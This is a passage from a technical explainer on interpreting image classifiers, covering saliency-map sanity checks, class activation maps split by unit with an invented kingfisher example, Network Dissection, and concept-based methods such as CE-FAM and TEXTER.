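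Grad-CAM's success is not clear-cut. On SSIM, which compares the local structure of two pictures, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two failing methods. This may be because all Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, and so structurally alike. The tests did not include the original class activation map.

For class activation maps, one can work out part of the answer. Suppose the class weights are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The typical size of the map at a position is then

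σ · √( Σ_k f_k(x,y)² )

In the two-channel example, this gives 4σ at the dog's face, σ and 3σ at the wheels, and 0 in the empty corner. Even the map for a meaningless class has its strongest values where the network is most active, which is usually on an object. So a map that highlights the object is weak evidence that the class weights are responsible.

Whether a method passes the test can also depend on the pictures used. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, trained and random networks may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. In one task, one network learned to name a digit and another to name a shape in the same pictures. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and produced a clearly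 different map for a random one. Both it and the plain gradient passed this modified test. A method can therefore fail the original test because of the pictures. Passing the original test doesn't guarantee a correct map either, since Grad-CAM passed and still highlighted a strip that had no effect.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists

Medical images are a demanding test because a finding may be smaller than a single cell of the map's grid. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds of heat map with outlines drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes, as expected with a coarse grid. It did better when the network was more confident.

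This result is a good reason not to use such maps to show a doctor where a finding is, but it is weaker evidence about whether they explain the network. If a network recognised a disease from a label on the film, an accurate map would highlight the label instead of the area radiologists would mark. Eshghi and colleagues note that a map can be sharp without being faithful to the network, and that a faithful map can reveal an unwanted shortcut.

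### Checks to run on a map

The covering test for units also works for maps. It compares how far the class's lead over the runner-up falls after hiding the highlighted area and after hiding an equally large area elsewhere. The cover should extend beyond the highlighted area, because the pixels responsible may lie outside it. A plain patch may trigger a class by itself, so it is best to repeat the test with a blurred patch and with a generated background. A more thorough version, called deletion, removes the most highlighted pixels first and records how quickly the confidence falls. Removing pixels in random order gives a baseline.

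Comparing a class's map with maps for the runner-up and an unrelated class helps show whether it is specific to that class. The maps need to come from the same run and share one colour scale that includes negative values. If the maps for "toaster" and "pomeranian" have the same shape, both mainly show where the network is active. The difference between the maps for the two leading classes is more informative, because it doesn't depend on anything shared by all the class weights.

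To test whether a map depends on what the network learned about a class, one can shuffle the class's weights among the channels and compute the map again, perhaps a hundred times. The feature maps stay the same, so the network doesn't have to be run again. If the shuffled maps for "dog" highlight the dog as strongly as the original does, the location comes from the activations and not from what the network learned about that class. One can then replace the weights of earlier layers with random ones and run the network again. Photographs with several objects are best for this check, because a map of a single object in the middle of the picture may look right for any weights.

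## Explaining one class score with both methods together

A class activation map shows where a score comes from, but not what the network found there. High values at a dog's head could come from a unit for snouts, a unit for fur or a unit for collars. With global average pooling and one linear layer, the score is also a sum over units:

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · F_k

Unit k therefore contributes w_k^c · F_k, its weight for the class times its pooled activation. Ranking the units by this product gives a short list, and generated images and photographs can then suggest what each unit on the list responds to.

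### An invented example

In this invented example, the last layer has four units on a 2 by 2 grid, and the photograph shows a kingfisher above a pond. The bird's head is in the top left cell, its body in the top right, open water in the bottom left and reeds in the bottom right. The table lists each activation multiplied by the unit's weight for "kingfisher".

| | Head | Body | Water | Reeds | Total |
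|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (weight 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Unit 2 (weight 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Unit 3 (weight 0.2) | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Unit 4 (weight −0.1) | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Class activation map | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 6.9 |

The bottom row splits the score of 6.9 by position, and the last column splits it by unit. The user then generates an image for each unit and looks up photographs that activate that unit.

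| Unit | Pooled activation | Generated image | Photographs | Tentative name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Dark spikes with an eye at one end | Kingfishers, herons, woodpeckers | Long beak |
| 2 | 4 | Shiny turquoise strands | Kingfishers, peacocks and, at lower activations, blue cars | Blue feathers |
| 3 | 10 | Ripples with broken reflections | Ponds, harbours, swimming pools | Water |
| 4 | 5 | Overlapping leaves | Hedges, reed beds | Foliage |

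In the resulting explanation, a long beak at the head added 3.0 to the score for "kingfisher", blue feathers (mostly on the body) added 2.4, water added 2.0, and foliage subtracted 0.5. Unit 3 has the highest pooled activation but only the third-largest contribution, because its weight is small.

To explain why the network preferred "kingfisher" to "heron", the user has to compare each feature's contributions to the two scores. If the weights for "heron" are 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, its score is 5.4. "Kingfisher" then leads by 1.5, the sum of 0 from the beak, 2.0 from the feathers, −1.0 from the water and 0.5 from the foliage. The beak contributes most to the "kingfisher" score but nothing to the lead, since herons have long beaks too.

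### Where this explanation could be wrong

Setting a unit's feature map to zero just before pooling lowers the score by exactly the unit's contribution, but covering the pixels under a cell of the map can have a quite different effect. The units' names are less certain than their contributions. For example, the blue cars suggest that unit 2 may respond to any shiny blue surface.

The user can test this explanation by painting the bird grey. If unit 2 needs the colour blue, its activation should fall to zero. With the other units unchanged, the score for "kingfisher" would fall to 4.5 and the score for "heron" to 5.0, so the network would classify the bird as a heron. If it doesn't, the user can check all four activations to see whether unit 2's name was wrong or another unit also changed.

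The ranking is also arbitrary in the way described earlier for maps. Adding 0.3 to every class's weight for unit 3 changes no probability, but it raises the water's contribution to "kingfisher" from 2.0 to 5.0 and moves the water to first place. The comparison with "heron" stays the same, so it is safer to report.

A real layer has many more units. If four units add 6.9 and 1,000 others add 0.01 each, the others add 10 in total. An explanation based on the leading four then omits more than half of the score. A list of leading units should therefore include how much of the score, or of the lead over another class, those units account for.

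### Class-specific units and the bag of words

Zhou and colleagues ranked units for whole classes in this way. They used AlexNet with two extra convolutional layers before pooling, trained separately on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scene photographs. They selected three classes from each dataset, took the three units with the largest weights for each class, and looked at the photographs that activated these units most, cropped to the relevant region. The leading units for "Lakeland terrier" included one for dog faces and one for body fur. Those for "living room" responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for "classroom" to blackboards, chairs and tables.

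Ranking units by weight describes the class, not any one photograph. The fireplace unit keeps its large weight when the room has no fireplace, but it then contributes almost nothing to the score. Weights also depend on the scale of the activations. In the kingfisher example, ranking by weight would put the feathers before the beak.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the network learns a "bag of words", with each class-specific unit as a word. The term comes from text analysis, where a program counts the words in a document and ignores their order. The network's last step ignores order in the same way, so exchanging the "head" and "water" columns in the first table would leave the unit totals and the score unchanged. The jumbled animals that Mahendran and Vedaldi generated for class outputs fit this description.

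The receptive field of a single cell, however, can cover most of the photograph, so a unit for dog faces can respond only to two eyes above a nose. Rearranging pieces of the photograph would then change the unit's activation, even though rearranging the finished cells would not. The receptive field can also include an object's surroundings. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, found several floppy-ear units in GoogLeNet that seem to differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them. Two units, or "words", may therefore represent the same object in different settings.

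Karjauv's tests suggest that the background usually has little effect on the cells inside the object's box, but they do not rule out an effect of neighbouring parts of the same object. The bag of words is best understood as describing how the network combines its last feature maps, and each entry in the bag already contains some information about arrangement.

### Giving units names automatically

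Interpreting units by eye is slow and subjective. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated it with Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. The method runs the network on all the photographs and then takes these steps for each unit:

1. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed.
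2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph and mark the area above the threshold.
3. Calculate the IoU between the marked areas and each concept's labelled areas, adding up the pixels over the whole collection before dividing.
4. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

That limit is very low. If a unit's marked area and a concept's labelled area each contain 1,000 pixels, 77 shared pixels are enough to pass it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the limit as unexplained and notes that even the best published examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues list ResNet-152 units on the project page with IoUs of 0.293 for trains, 0.216 for dogs and 0.126 for plants.

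These values are low partly because the method marks only the strongest 0.5% of activations. If a concept covers ten times as much area as the unit's marks, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every mark lies on the concept. A low value can therefore mean that a unit responds to one part of an object or that it often responds to something else. Bau and colleagues report that changing the limit changed the number of named units but not the order of the networks they compared.

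In one study, online workers judged whether automatically generated names fitted the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each unit, a worker saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In conv5, workers accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Some disagreements between the names and the descriptions were about emphasis. For example, people associated one unit with windows, while the program labelled it as a chequered texture. Workers saw only images that strongly activated the unit, so the study doesn't show whether a name predicts the unit's response to other photographs.

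Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are the right parts to name. A class score can be split equally well among other directions in activation space. Suppose two units have pooled activations of 4 and 2 and weights of 1 and 0, so they contribute 4 and 0 to the score. Rotating the activation and weight vectors by 45 degrees gives activations of 4.24 and 1.41 and weights of 0.71 and 0.71. The contributions are now 3 and 1, but the score is still 4.

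When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of conv5, the number of different concepts they could match to individual directions fell by 80%. If all directions were equally meaningful, the number would have stayed about the same. This supports splitting a score by the network's own units, although it doesn't show that these are the best possible parts to split it into.

The architecture used for class activation maps may make units easier to name. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled conv5 to 768 channels and added global average pooling. Many more units then matched a concept, while accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points. They changed the width and the pooling together, so the gain may come from the extra channels alone.

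Naming a unit does not show that it affected a decision. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) therefore also uses named units to explain individual predictions. In a network with global average pooling, a unit's contribution to a class score is its pooled activation multiplied by its weight for that class.

### Pictures instead of names, and groups instead of units

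Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues prefer to label units with pictures rather than names because a word such as "ear" doesn't distinguish one floppy-ear unit from another. They pair each activation with a generated image of what the unit responds to and call the result a semantic dictionary. They then estimate the unit's effect on a class by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the class score. When only global average pooling and a linear layer follow the unit, this gives the same split as the kingfisher table. In the earlier layers they mostly examine, it is only an approximation.

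With the article's interactive diagrams, a user can see that a floppy-ear unit supported the class for a photograph of a Labrador retriever, display where the unit was active, and trace the effect back to units in earlier layers. The article demonstrates these displays on examples but reports no user study. The closest user study is Colin and colleagues' clicking task, which also combined generated images, photographs and heat maps, but participants did not have to explain a class score.

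A layer has tens of thousands of combinations of unit and position, far too many to read. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore group activations that occur together, using non-negative matrix factorisation. They arrange the activations in a table A with one row per position and one column per channel, and approximate it as

A ≈ U · V

Each row of V defines a group as a mixture of channels, and U gives the strength of each group at each position. Neither table contains negative numbers, so groups can only add to each other. If the channels for beaks and bird eyes respond in the same places, one group can replace both. The groups are specific to one photograph and must be recalculated for the next. Using fewer groups makes the result easier to read but loses more detail.

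Two methods from 2023, both described in *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), develop these ideas. CRAFT, by Fel, Picard and colleagues, also uses non-negative matrix factorisation. It treats each vector as a concept, marks the regions of a photograph where the concept appears and illustrates it with sample images. Concept relevance propagation, by Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, divides the class score among earlier units, as layer-wise relevance propagation does, but follows only the share that passes through a chosen concept. If a channel receives 4 points of a class score of 10, the method traces those 4 back to the pixels. The resulting map shows which pixels contributed to the score through that channel, and its values add up to the channel's contribution.

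Kuroki and Yamasaki object that users of both methods must work out for themselves what a concept means. Their method, CE-FAM, starts from words. A small added network learns to convert the classifier's activations into the image codes of CLIP, which can be compared with text. CE-FAM computes the gradient of the match between the image code and a phrase such as "blue feather", and uses it to weight a heat map, as in Grad-CAM. To measure the phrase's contribution, CE-FAM replaces the channels most important to it with an average value, one after another, and records how far the class score falls.

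The heat maps were tested against Broden's outlines. For ResNet-50, a map counted as a hit if it scored above 0.5 on a scale where a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. When only each method's best-ranked map was considered, CE-FAM had hits in 14.9% of cases, compared with 10.5% and 4.8% for two methods that assign a concept to single channels. Combining channels evidently helps, but most regions were still inaccurate. For colours, both single-channel methods had more hits than CE-FAM when each method was allowed four maps.

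The contributions have no such reference, so the evidence for them consists of examples. In one, ResNet-50 misclassified an indigo bunting as a goldfinch, and CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the correct class. When Kuroki and Yamasaki covered the yellow regions, the network predicted the correct class. This is the right kind of test, though one photograph proves little about the method in general.

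### From the leading units to a description

In December 2025, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, combined the choice of units, a generated image and words in a method called TEXTER. It explains a prediction in four steps:

1. Score each unit's contribution to the predicted class and keep the six highest.
2. Use MACO to generate an image that strongly activates all six.
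3. Convert the network's code for this image into a CLIP code.
4. Compare this code with a list of phrases and return the closest three.

For the first step, TEXTER uses integrated gradients. It raises all activations gradually from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient of the class score along the way, and multiplies each unit's activation by its average gradient. If the last layer is linear, each unit's gradient always equals its weight, so the result is again the weight times the pooled activation.

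For each class, the list contains 100 phrases that a language model wrote about the class and 30 that a vision-language model wrote about the photograph. Text-To-Concept, an earlier method, compares such phrases with the whole photograph. For a photograph the classifier labelled "cat", Text-To-Concept returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the generated images to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. For a vision transformer, the figure was 11%, but it rose to 99% when TEXTER used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of ordinary units. These results show that the units or features it used are enough to produce the class, but not that the photograph contained the same patterns as the generated image.

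The next table gives the ResNet-50 results for the phrases. The first two rows show how well CLIP matches the phrases to images. For the last two, another program located what each phrase describes in the photograph, and the researchers added or removed those regions and recorded the class score.

| Test | Random phrases from the list | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with TEXTER's generated images | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
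| Match with the original photographs | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Adding regions (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Removing regions (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |

The first row favours TEXTER because TEXTER chose its phrases to match those same images. The last two rows are better evidence, since they depend on the classifier's response to the photograph, but TEXTER's lead over random phrases is small. Random phrases do fairly well because the whole list already concerns the predicted classes. Relying on such a list is also a weakness, because if a classifier recognises a class by a watermark and no phrase mentions watermarks, TEXTER cannot report it. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible phrase may not describe the evidence the classifier used. All their tests were automatic, with no human participants.

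TEXTER's phrases also do not indicate where the evidence is in the image. In a network with global average pooling, a class activation map made from the chosen units alone can show this. For units 1 and 2 in the kingfisher example, the values are 3.1 at the head, 2.3 at the body and 0 elsewhere. This partial map accounts for 5.4 of the score of 6.9 and shows that the words "long beak" and "blue feathers" leave out the water.
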